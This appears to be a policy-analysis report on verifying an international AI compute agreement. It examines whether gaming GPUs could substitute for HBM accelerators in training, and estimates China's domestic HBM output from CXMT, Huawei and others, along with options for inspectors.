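An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory each second. To run at full speed, it therefore has to do about 295 operations for each byte it reads. If a task requires fewer, the chip's processing units sit idle part of the time.

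Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two square matrices that are *N* numbers wide takes about 2*N*³ operations. In 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each, the chip reads two matrices and writes one, or 6*N*² bytes in all:

operations per byte = 2*N*³ ÷ 6*N*² = *N* ÷ 3

For matrices 4,096 wide, this gives 1,365 operations per byte, more than four times what the H100 needs. The H100 could do this multiplication at full speed with 0.72 terabytes per second of bandwidth, well under half of what a gaming card has.

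When generating text for one user, by contrast, the chip has to read every parameter for each new token (a word or part of a word) and uses it only once, for one multiplication and one addition. That is two operations for two bytes, or one per byte, which limits the H100 to 0.3 percent of its peak speed. Serving many users together helps, because the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them. But Patel and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that each conversation also has its own cache of earlier text, which the chip has to reread for every token. Serving more users together doesn't reduce this rereading.

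Training uses very large batches. The textbook's rule of thumb is that a GPU stays busy if it processes more than about 300 tokens at once, and the Puro cards processed 8,192. The table gives the number of 16-bit operations per byte that each chip needs to reach its peak speed.

| Chip | Memory | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
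| H100 | HBM | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | HBM | 989 | 4.8 | 206 |
| H20-3e | HBM | about 150 | 4.8 | 31 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR | 504 | 1.8 | 280 |
| RTX 5090 | GDDR | 210 | 1.8 | 116 |

All of these are far below 1,365. The RTX 5090 has a fifth of the H200's speed but more than a third of its bandwidth, so it has more bandwidth relative to its speed. Nvidia designed the H20-3e to comply with US export controls. According to *GQLA* (2026), it has more bandwidth than the H800, another export version, but only about a seventh of the computing speed. The H20-3e would rank at least as high as the H800 in a count of HBM, though it would be much worse for training.

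GDDR does become a bottleneck for faster processors. To reach its advertised 4-bit speed, the Rubin CPX would need to perform 15,000 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory. Multiplying 4,096-wide matrices of 4-bit numbers takes only about 5,500 operations per byte, so the matrices would have to be more than 11,000 wide to reach that speed.

### Memory capacity and slow links

The roofline calculation assumes the data fits in the chip's memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip has to store the gradients (the corrections to each parameter) and the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters themselves. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes, as much as 500 RTX 5090s or 114 H200s hold. Intermediate results need additional memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a single text of 16,000 tokens adds 68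 gigabytes.

Software can reduce this problem. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps the model in the server's ordinary memory and sends parts of it to whichever graphics card is free. To save space, the cards discard most intermediate results and recalculate them later. With RoundPipe, eight RTX 4090s, each with 24 gigabytes of memory, reached at least 76 percent of the speed that the best existing software achieved on eight A800s, an older HBM accelerator. The 4090 server cost $2.32 an hour, compared with $8.16 for the A800s. These tests were for fine-tuning existing models on a single server, which is much easier than training a large model from scratch. The comparison also somewhat favors the 4090s, because RoundPipe made the A800s faster too on the larger models.

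Training on gaming cards can cost far more without such software. *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 7 billion parameters on RTX 4090s by updating one block of parameters at a time. This method cost 2.6 percent as much as ordinary training on the same cards.

Attention and the optimizer can also use a lot of bandwidth. Attention compares each token with the others in a text, and a simple program would write all those comparisons to memory. The software in the Puro run avoided this by working on small pieces in the processor's on-chip memory. The optimizer, which updates the parameters, does very little arithmetic per byte, but it runs only once per training step, and a step in the first phase of the Puro run took about 13 seconds. Even a single RTX 5090 could read and rewrite 16 bytes for each of the model's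 2 billion parameters in 0.04 seconds.

The links between cards are a more serious limitation. Two RTX 5090s in the same server can exchange at most 128 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for H200s. Nvidia's driver also blocks direct transfers between gaming cards. *Puro-2B* describes how its developers modified the driver, which raised the two-way speed from 32 to 111 gigabytes per second, and made a similar change for transfers between servers. An agreement therefore shouldn't rely on software restrictions to keep gaming cards out of training clusters.

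Cards can tolerate slow links if they do enough work between exchanges. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) calculates that each H100 needs about 2,475 tokens per step to hide the time spent exchanging gradients between servers. That figure matches a simple formula:

tokens per card = peak speed of one card ÷ network speed of its server

For the Puro servers, the formula gives about 4,200 tokens. With 96 cards, each card processed around 65,000 tokens per step, but the speed per card was still 19 percent lower than with 24 cards.

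A much larger cluster would have less slack. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 62.9 million tokens per step to train its V3 model. At 4,200 tokens per GPU, that is enough for about 15,000 RTX 5090s, which together compute about as fast as 3,200 H100s. To use more GPUs than that, a developer would have to divide the model itself among servers, as DeepSeek did, or buy a faster network.

Developers can also train over ordinary internet connections by letting groups of chips work separately and combine their results less often. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way on H100s spread across three continents, though those H100s had fast links within each server, which gaming cards lack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a secret training run split among 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. If this cost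 30 percent more than using one site, a government could easily afford it. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have published a run of that size on gaming cards.

### How many cards would match an HBM cluster

The table compares three clusters with the computing speed of 10,000 H100s, using the prices and specifications in *Puro-2B*. The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card with the same logic die as the RTX 5090. Nvidia halves the RTX 5090's speed for the more precise arithmetic that training uses, but doesn't do this to the RTX PRO 6000.

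| | H200 | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 10,000 | 19,600 | 47,200 |
| HBM stacks | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total memory | 1.4 million GB | 1.9 million GB | 1.5 million GB |
| Total bandwidth (TB/s) | 48,000 | 35,000 | 85,000 |
| Power for the cards alone | 7 MW | 12 MW | 27 MW |
| Cost per hour | $40,000 | $37,000 | $15,000 |

The RTX 5090 price is the developers' estimate of their hardware and electricity costs, spread over five years, while the other two prices are market rents. Judging by those rents, the RTX PRO 6000 costs about as much as the H200 for the same computing power.

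Chips run below their peak speeds in practice. In the 96-card Puro run, each RTX 5090 averaged about 192 trillion operations per second in a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. An H200 has a peak of about 1,550 trillion with the same mixture. If it reached 40 percent of that, it would match 3.2 RTX 5090s, and at 73 percent, the Puro cluster's own rate with 24 cards, it would match 5.9. A cluster of 10,000 H200s would therefore match between 32,000 and 59,000 RTX 5090s, if the network could keep up.

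Reinforcement learning might raise the penalty for using gaming cards, because the model generates a lot of text during training. The cards have plenty of memory bandwidth in total, but a large model would have to be split among many of them, and generating each token would require sending data over the slow links between them.

A violation could need far fewer than 10,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits that several proposals place on total training operations. The next table shows how much hardware it would take to reach each limit in 100 days at the speed of the 96-card Puro run.

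| Limit on training operations | RTX 5090s | Power for the cards | Cost at $0.31 per card-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> (MIRI's draft) | 600 | 0.35 MW | $450,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 6,000 | 3.5 MW | $4.5 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 600,000 | 350 MW | $450 million |

The bottom row is much too optimistic, since the network would slow a cluster of that size a lot. The top row is quite realistic. Patel and Singh give 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for training GPT-3 and about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the largest original Llama 3 model, which has 70 billion parameters. A state could therefore train a model on the scale of Llama 3 with several thousand gaming cards and no HBM.

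The Puro run used about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which is above the level at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring training (10<sup>22</sup>) but far below the level it would ban. The 96 cards had the 16-bit speed of about 20 H100s, above the draft's threshold of 16 for monitoring a cluster. But the draft's definition of AI chips might not cover a gaming card.

### Choices for a treaty

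Counting chips by performance would cover accelerators with any type of memory. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 on the US measure, total processing performance, and the RTX PRO 6000 about 8,100, both above the US threshold of 4,800. The H20-3e, which has a lot of HBM, would score only about 2,400, so an agreement that used this measure alone would miss it. It would be better to control any chip that exceeds either the performance threshold or the memory threshold.

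Ordinary people own gaming cards, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that monitoring consumer hardware could violate their privacy. A limit on groups of cards would be less intrusive. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s has the same 16-bit speed as 76 RTX 5090s, so sellers could report anyone who bought more than, say, 50. A state could still spread its purchases across many small buyers. *Mechanisms* says whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice attempts to pool large amounts of consumer hardware, which seems reasonable for 47,000 cards but doubtful for 600.

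The parties could instead accept the gap if exploiting it would cost more than an agreed amount. This would work for a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, because a cluster that draws 350 megawatts is hard to hide. It would not work for a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, because the hardware could fit in an ordinary office building. At 10<sup>25</sup>, the cards would draw 3.5 megawatts, little enough that satellites might miss them. The gap would also widen as training becomes more efficient. *Mechanisms* cites an estimate that efficiency roughly triples each year, so a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations now would take 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years. The parties would therefore need to review the agreed cost at least once a year.

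Monitoring logic fabs would help because every substitute for HBM still needs logic dies. An RTX 5090's die is about 750 square millimeters, large enough to stand out in a foundry's order records. About 67 fit on a wafer, and about 40 of those would work at a 60 percent yield. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 1,200 wafers for RTX 5090s or 500 for RTX PRO 6000s, compared with about 220 for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. A state that avoided HBM to evade a count of memory would need two to five times as many advanced logic wafers, which would make it easier to catch by counting logic. Cerebras's processors would be even easier to spot, since each one takes up an entire wafer.

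As in Huawei's case, inspectors could use foundries' order records instead of putting cameras in every fab. However, Nvidia has legitimate reasons to order many graphics dies, so the records would only be useful if inspectors also knew who bought the finished cards in bulk. For a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations or lower, an agreement would probably need both order records and records of bulk sales. It would also need sales records from before it took effect, because a state could have bought 6,000 gaming cards years earlier without breaking any rule.

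## Assessing China's own memory and packaging output

Monitoring the established memory makers would also miss any high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that China makes for itself. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers, so their records cover nearly all of today's supply. As of late 2026, Chinese companies make samples and small batches, but none seems to make HBM in volume. A year of Chinese production might supply about 100,000 accelerators if the companies' plans go badly, or 1.5 million if they go well. Even 100,000 would be enough to fill the largest hidden cluster that *How to Catch a GPU* considers plausible.

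### CXMT's progress

CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, has three fabs in Hefei and Beijing. In October 2025 DIGITIMES reported that the company would start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. The South Korean outlet Digital Today reported that CXMT would switch 60,000 of its 300,000 wafers a month to HBM and reach mass production by the end of 2026. The first stacks would have eight DRAM dies, and stacks of twelve would follow in 2027, according to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*. DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reported that CXMT chose the same bonding process as SK Hynix.

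CXMT's HBM3 then fell behind schedule. The company had planned to launch it in the first half of 2026 but had placed no orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Its HBM3E, however, arrived early, and in August The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making it in small quantities. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon were testing HBM3E with their processors, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027, according to a summary in The Investor, a South Korean business site.

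The most detailed account is Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (late October 2026). Two people familiar with the matter put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months.

These reports are compatible if the August production was for samples and the October plan was for the first deliveries that customers could use in products. The 60,000 wafers a month would then be a target for converted capacity, which CXMT is far from using. The change from HBM3 to HBM3E may also be smaller than it sounds, because one of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. CXMT's product would be hard to classify under an agreement that defined memory by its generation name.

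It is unclear which production steps the yield covers. If 20 to 30 percent is the share of finished stacks that work, it is consistent with the 25 percent that Wang and colleagues estimated for CXMT's HBM3. If it is the share of good dies before stacking, and 70 percent of stacks then work, the overall yield is only 14 to 21 percent.

### What CXMT's filings reveal

CXMT sold shares in Shanghai in July 2026, so it had to publish a good deal about its business, but it disclosed very little about HBM. Its draft prospectus (2025) lists two product families, DDR for computers and servers and LPDDR mainly for phones and laptops. The glossary defines graphics memory but not HBM. Everything outside the two families, including research services and manufacturing for other companies, brought in 371 million yuan (about $52 million) in the first half of 2025. At $15 a gigabyte, HBM sales of that size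 would supply at most 27,000 accelerators with 128 gigabytes each.

A product's absence from a filing is weak evidence about later months, though. The prospectus didn't list LPDDR6, a new phone memory, among CXMT's products either, but CXMT disclosed in its next half-year report that customers already had LPDDR6 samples, according to TrendForce.

The filings are more useful on capacity. In its reply to the Shanghai exchange's questions (2025), CXMT reported that its capacity utilization rose from 85 percent in 2022 to 95 percent in the first half of 2025. With so little spare capacity, it would have to make less ordinary DRAM to produce HBM at scale. The company estimated that it would not make a profit in 2026 if it sold 30,000 fewer wafers a month at unchanged prices, so switching 60,000 wafers to a product with poor yields would have looked reckless at the time.

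Memory prices then soared, and CXMT earned 77.6 billion yuan ($11.6 billion) in the first half of 2026, with a gross margin of 85 percent, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit*. Its share sale raised another 57.9 billion yuan, almost twice the 29.5 billion it had planned. The Chinese trade newspaper 中国电子报 listed HBM research among the uses for the money.

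CXMT can therefore afford to make HBM at a loss, but ordinary DRAM is now a much better business. With SK Hynix's die sizes and a 25 percent yield, an HBM wafer gives about an eighth as many working gigabytes as an ordinary DRAM wafer, so HBM would have to sell for about eight times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer. A company free to choose would probably wait for better yields. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes the early start of production to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on importing equipment.

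### Huawei's memory without a named maker

Downing (2026) points out in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that Huawei ships its own HBM without a named source. The company announced two types for its Ascend 950 accelerators in September 2025. HiBL 1.0 is the cheaper one, for reading prompts and for recommendation systems. HiZQ 2.0 is for training and for generating text, and provides 144 gigabytes of capacity and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Huawei calls both high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI doesn't count the Ascend 950PR's memory as HBM. Inspectors would have to measure that memory's bandwidth density to decide whether an agreement covered it.

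Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026. Each chip would need 72 DRAM dies of 16 gigabits to reach 144 gigabytes. If 70 percent of packages work, Huawei would need about 25 million good dies. At 500 dies per wafer and a 25 percent yield, that is nearly 200,000 wafers, so CXMT would have had to process about 16,000 HBM wafers a month throughout the year. This is hard to reconcile with CXMT only preparing for limited production in October. Huawei may have another supplier or dies it bought earlier, but the estimate is most likely too high.

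Huawei is also working on a more radical design. It will present a paper on a custom HBM stack with built-in memory controllers and five layers joined by wafer-on-wafer hybrid bonding at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in February 2027, according to Yicai's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). The stack has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, so it could match HBM4's bandwidth with each line running at half the speed, which would be very attractive to a company with older DRAM technology.

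Wafer-on-wafer bonding joins whole wafers and cuts them into stacks afterward. Ordinary HBM makers test their dies first and stack only the good ones, but whole-wafer bonding combines good and bad dies at random. If a fraction *y* of the dies on each wafer work, then:

share of five-layer stacks with no bad die = *y*<sup>5</sup>

If 90 percent of dies were good, 59 percent of stacks would work before any bonding losses. The share of working stacks would fall to 33 percent if 80 percent of dies were good, and to 0.5 percent at the 35 percent that Wang and colleagues estimated for CXMT's HBM3 dies. Spare circuits could make some defective stacks usable, but Huawei would still need a mature DRAM process with high yields.

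The design doesn't need a machine to place individual memory dies, so a register limited to the bonders that SK Hynix and Samsung use today would miss the whole production line. The register should also include wafer-to-wafer bonders. At the same conference, CXMT will present its own work on copper-to-copper wafer bonding.

Nobody outside Huawei seems to know how soon its HBM design could enter production. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) says the original report did not establish a production timeline. National Business Daily's *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (2026) says it is unclear whether the design is linked to the memory in the Ascend 950. Huawei's talk on February 16 may clarify some of these points.

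### Other memory makers and the packaging houses

YMTC, which makes flash memory in Wuhan, is the most important newcomer. It is building three plants, each with a planned capacity of 100,000 wafers a month, and about half the capacity of the new plant now starting up is reportedly for DRAM, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026). At full output, that would be 50,000 DRAM wafers a month from a plant most people would take for a flash factory. YMTC is also reportedly working on HBM. The evidence is thin because it comes from a blog that relays other reports.

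YMTC controls XMC, a foundry in the same city. Tom's Hardware reported that XMC began a project to package HBM with hybrid bonding and bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month. An inspectorate should also list SwaySure, a Shenzhen DRAM company that US officials link to Huawei.

China has several large packaging companies, but their capacity to package accelerators with HBM is harder to establish. JCET showed a packaging design for HBM3E in 2026, with a bandwidth of 960 gigabytes per second per stack, but Wccftech reports that the company lacks the capacity to manufacture it. Tongfu has relevant skills from packaging processors for AMD, but this doesn't prove that it can join HBM to logic in volume. SJ Semiconductor is the most likely of the three to be doing CoWoS-class packaging on a large scale.

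Huawei's output gives a minimum for China's advanced packaging output. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 510,000 Ascends with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and Chinese plants presumably packaged nearly all of them. If 16 packages fit on a wafer and 70 percent work, packaging that many chips in a year requires about 3,800 interposer wafers a month, around 5 percent of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025. Packages for Cambricon and other designers would add to this total.

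### How many accelerators China could make

AI Frontiers published the best-known forecast in February 2026. It expected Chinese companies to produce about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100. It assumed eight stacks per accelerator and a packaging yield of 70 percent. The numbers agree only if the 7 million units are stacks:

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500

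If the seven million units in the forecast were individual DRAM dies, with eight in each stack, they would supply only about 77,000 accelerators. Seven million stacks contain 56 million DRAM dies, which would take about 37,000 wafers a month at a 25 percent yield. CXMT didn't come close to that in 2026, so the forecast was at least a year too early.

The next table estimates a full year of output from Chinese memory alone, without stockpiles or smuggling. It assumes accelerators with eight stacks of eight dies, or 64 DRAM dies in all, and uses this formula:

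accelerators = wafers × 500 × memory yield × packaging yield ÷ 64

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers a month | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Memory yield, including stacking | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Accelerators that the memory could supply | 98,000 | 490,000 | 2.4 million |
| Accelerators that packaging plants could finish | 510,000 | 750,000 | 1.5 million |
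| Accelerators that logic dies could supply | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 5 million |
| **Result** | **98,000** | **490,000** | **1.5 million** |
| What limits output | Memory | Memory | Packaging |
| Memory used, as a share of world HBM output in 2025 | 0.8% | 4% | 10% |

For wafers, the low case doubles Epoch AI's figure for CXMT's capacity at the end of 2025, which is 5,000 wafers a month. The middle case uses the forecast for the end of 2026 that Epoch AI cites, and the high case uses CXMT's full plan. For yield, the low case treats Reuters' figure as die yield, the middle case treats it as overall yield, and the high case assumes that CXMT catches up with the weaker yields of established makers in 2024.

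For packaging, the low case uses the 510,000 Ascends with foreign memory, and the middle case adds Epoch AI's 240,000 with Chinese memory. The high case doubles the middle one because TSMC roughly doubled its capacity in a year. The logic figures are SemiAnalysis's estimate of what Huawei could have made in 2025 with enough memory, Epoch AI's estimate of all Ascends in 2026, and SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 with unlimited memory. The 2025 estimate includes some chips with logic dies from TSMC.

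Dividing 2025 HBM sales of $35.1 billion by $15 a gigabyte gives a world total of about 2.3 billion gigabytes. World output has grown since then, so China's share of 2027 production would be smaller than the table suggests. If each Chinese accelerator equals one H100, the low case has the computing power of about 39,000 Blackwells. TSMC's converted display factory in Tainan could package that many Blackwells in about two days.

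China's output in 2027 will probably fall between the low and middle cases. Most wafers that CXMT starts after spring 2027 will end up in accelerators that ship in 2028. The high case is unlikely before 2028 because it requires twice the wafers and twice the yield of the middle case.

The limit on production is also least certain in the high case. The packaging figure is a rough minimum, and if packaging capacity were higher, memory would again be the limit.

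Yield affects output as much as the number of wafers does, and it is much harder to observe. If CXMT kept running 30,000 HBM wafers a month and raised its memory yield from 25 to 50 percent, it could supply almost a million accelerators instead of 490,000, without a new building or machine.

### Three treaty situations

The records of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would be useful whether or not China joined an agreement, but for different purposes.

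| | What foreign makers' records would reveal | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| China joins and declares everything | How many foreign stacks Chinese owners should be able to account for | All Chinese-made stacks, which need their own accounts |
| China joins but hides a line | Whether a seized accelerator contains foreign memory | The hidden line's entire output |
| China stays out | The most accelerators that China could build with foreign memory | All production from Chinese memory |

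If China joined an agreement and declared everything, a small team of inspectors could cover CXMT's wafer production, since the company has only three fabs. They would also have to track the dies after they leave the fabs, because CXMT contracts out the packaging of its ordinary chips. The company's filings would do little to identify its customers. Distributors bought 73 percent of its output by value in the first half of 2025, and the company refers to some direct buyers only by letters, such as "Customer C".

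Low yields would make the accounts harder to check. In the middle case, CXMT would process 180 million HBM dies a year and lose 135 million of them. If it understated its yield by one percentage point, it could hide 1.8 million good dies, enough for nearly 20,000 accelerators. Inspectors would therefore have to count rejected dies and watch the plant destroy them, as with failed packages.

**China joins but hides a production line.** At a 25 percent memory yield, 10,000 accelerators need about 7,300 wafers, which over a year is 610 a month, or 0.2 percent of CXMT's total capacity. If the company still uses 95 percent of its capacity, the idle 5 percent could process about 25 times as many. CXMT could also staff the line easily, since it had 15,300 employees in mid-2025 and a small line might need about a hundred.

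A hidden line could also be outside CXMT. With a steady supply of DRAM wafers, a line the size of XMC's could provide memory for about 49,000 accelerators a year. Inspectors would therefore have to visit YMTC's flash plants and XMC as well as the declared DRAM fabs.

Foreign records would be most useful after inspectors found an undeclared accelerator. If its memory stacks matched no foreign shipment, and their dies did not use a foreign maker's design, the memory must have come from a Chinese line. Inspectors could then compare the dies with samples from each declared fab. Until inspectors found such an accelerator, the foreign records would not show that the line existed.

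If China stays out of an agreement, other governments would have to estimate its output from outside, and the range from 98,000 to 1.5 million accelerators shows how rough the estimate would be. Foreign records would help narrow the estimate of how many accelerators contain Chinese memory. If outsiders estimated that China had made 750,000 HBM accelerators in a year, and foreign stacks could account for at most 510,000, then at least 240,000 would contain Chinese memory. But this method depends on knowing how much of the old stockpile is left.

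CXMT's reports to shareholders would be another source for as long as Chinese regulators let it publish them. Market research is less reliable. The Investor and Reuters both cite Counterpoint on CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue in the same quarter of 2026, but one gives 7 percent and the other 10. Outsiders could also buy Ascend accelerators and take them apart, which would identify the memory but not show how many accelerators were made.

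An outside estimate would soon be out of date too. CXMT's total capacity could reach 500,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, according to TrendForce. TweakTown reports a Citrini Research forecast that Chinese capacity could reach 1.41 million wafers a month by 2030, with new fabs taking only 12 months to build. If a fifth of that went to HBM, China would have more HBM capacity than SK Hynix has today.

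### Two readings of the trend

On one reading, poor yields will keep China well behind for years. CXMT missed its target for HBM3, and its first HBM3E performs like the previous generation. People familiar with the company told The Information that it is three to five years behind the leaders, who have already moved on to HBM4. Reuters also reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised accelerator prices by 20 to 50 percent, which is evidence of a memory shortage. Counterpoint's Neil Shah calls CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale". On this view, export controls are working, and an agreement could treat Chinese memory as a minor gap for some time.

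The controls may instead be creating a supply of memory that nobody outside China can monitor. Chinese designers used to buy HBM from Samsung, whose records inspectors could have checked. Now they pay several times the normal price on the black market, test CXMT's memory and wait for it to improve. CXMT would have little reason to sell stacks it makes at a 25 percent yield if its customers could buy Korean ones.

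An objection to the second reading is that China would have built an HBM industry anyway. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to Reuters, and the controls only arrived that December, so they probably sped up a project that already existed. The case is also weak evidence about strict controls, because AI Frontiers reports that Washington kept CXMT off its main trade blacklist after lobbying by Japan, whose toolmaker Tokyo Electron earns 45 percent of its revenue in China.

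The first reading is more persuasive for limiting total computing power in China, at least through 2027, but the second matters more for verification because a violator needs far less memory than a competitive industry does. Even output in the low case would supply ten clusters of 10,000 accelerators each.

Letting China buy finished accelerators might slow the growth of unmonitored memory. AI Frontiers notes that the United States now allows sales of Nvidia's H200, which gives Chinese companies better memory than Chinese chips have. The memory stacks in each H200 appear in a foreign maker's records, so inspectors would at least know they exist. But China would have more computing power in the meantime.

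Several observations over the next two years would help decide between the readings:

| Observation | Evidence for a lasting gap | Evidence for a growing unmonitored supply |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM yield at the end of 2027 | Still below 30% | Above 50% |
| Memory inside new Ascends | Mostly Korean | Mostly Chinese |
| Products from T-Head and Cambricon with CXMT's memory | None by the end of 2027 | On sale in 2027 |
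| Black-market price of an HBM3E stack | Still around $4,000 | Close to the normal price |
| Machines in new Chinese HBM lines | Old foreign models | New Chinese models |

The price is the easiest of these to misread, because it would also fall if smuggling became easier or if Chinese companies bought more H200s. Yield would be the best single measure, but outsiders would have to get it from anonymous sources. The memory inside new Ascends is much easier to check, because TechInsights could take apart a few 950DTs as it did with the 910C.
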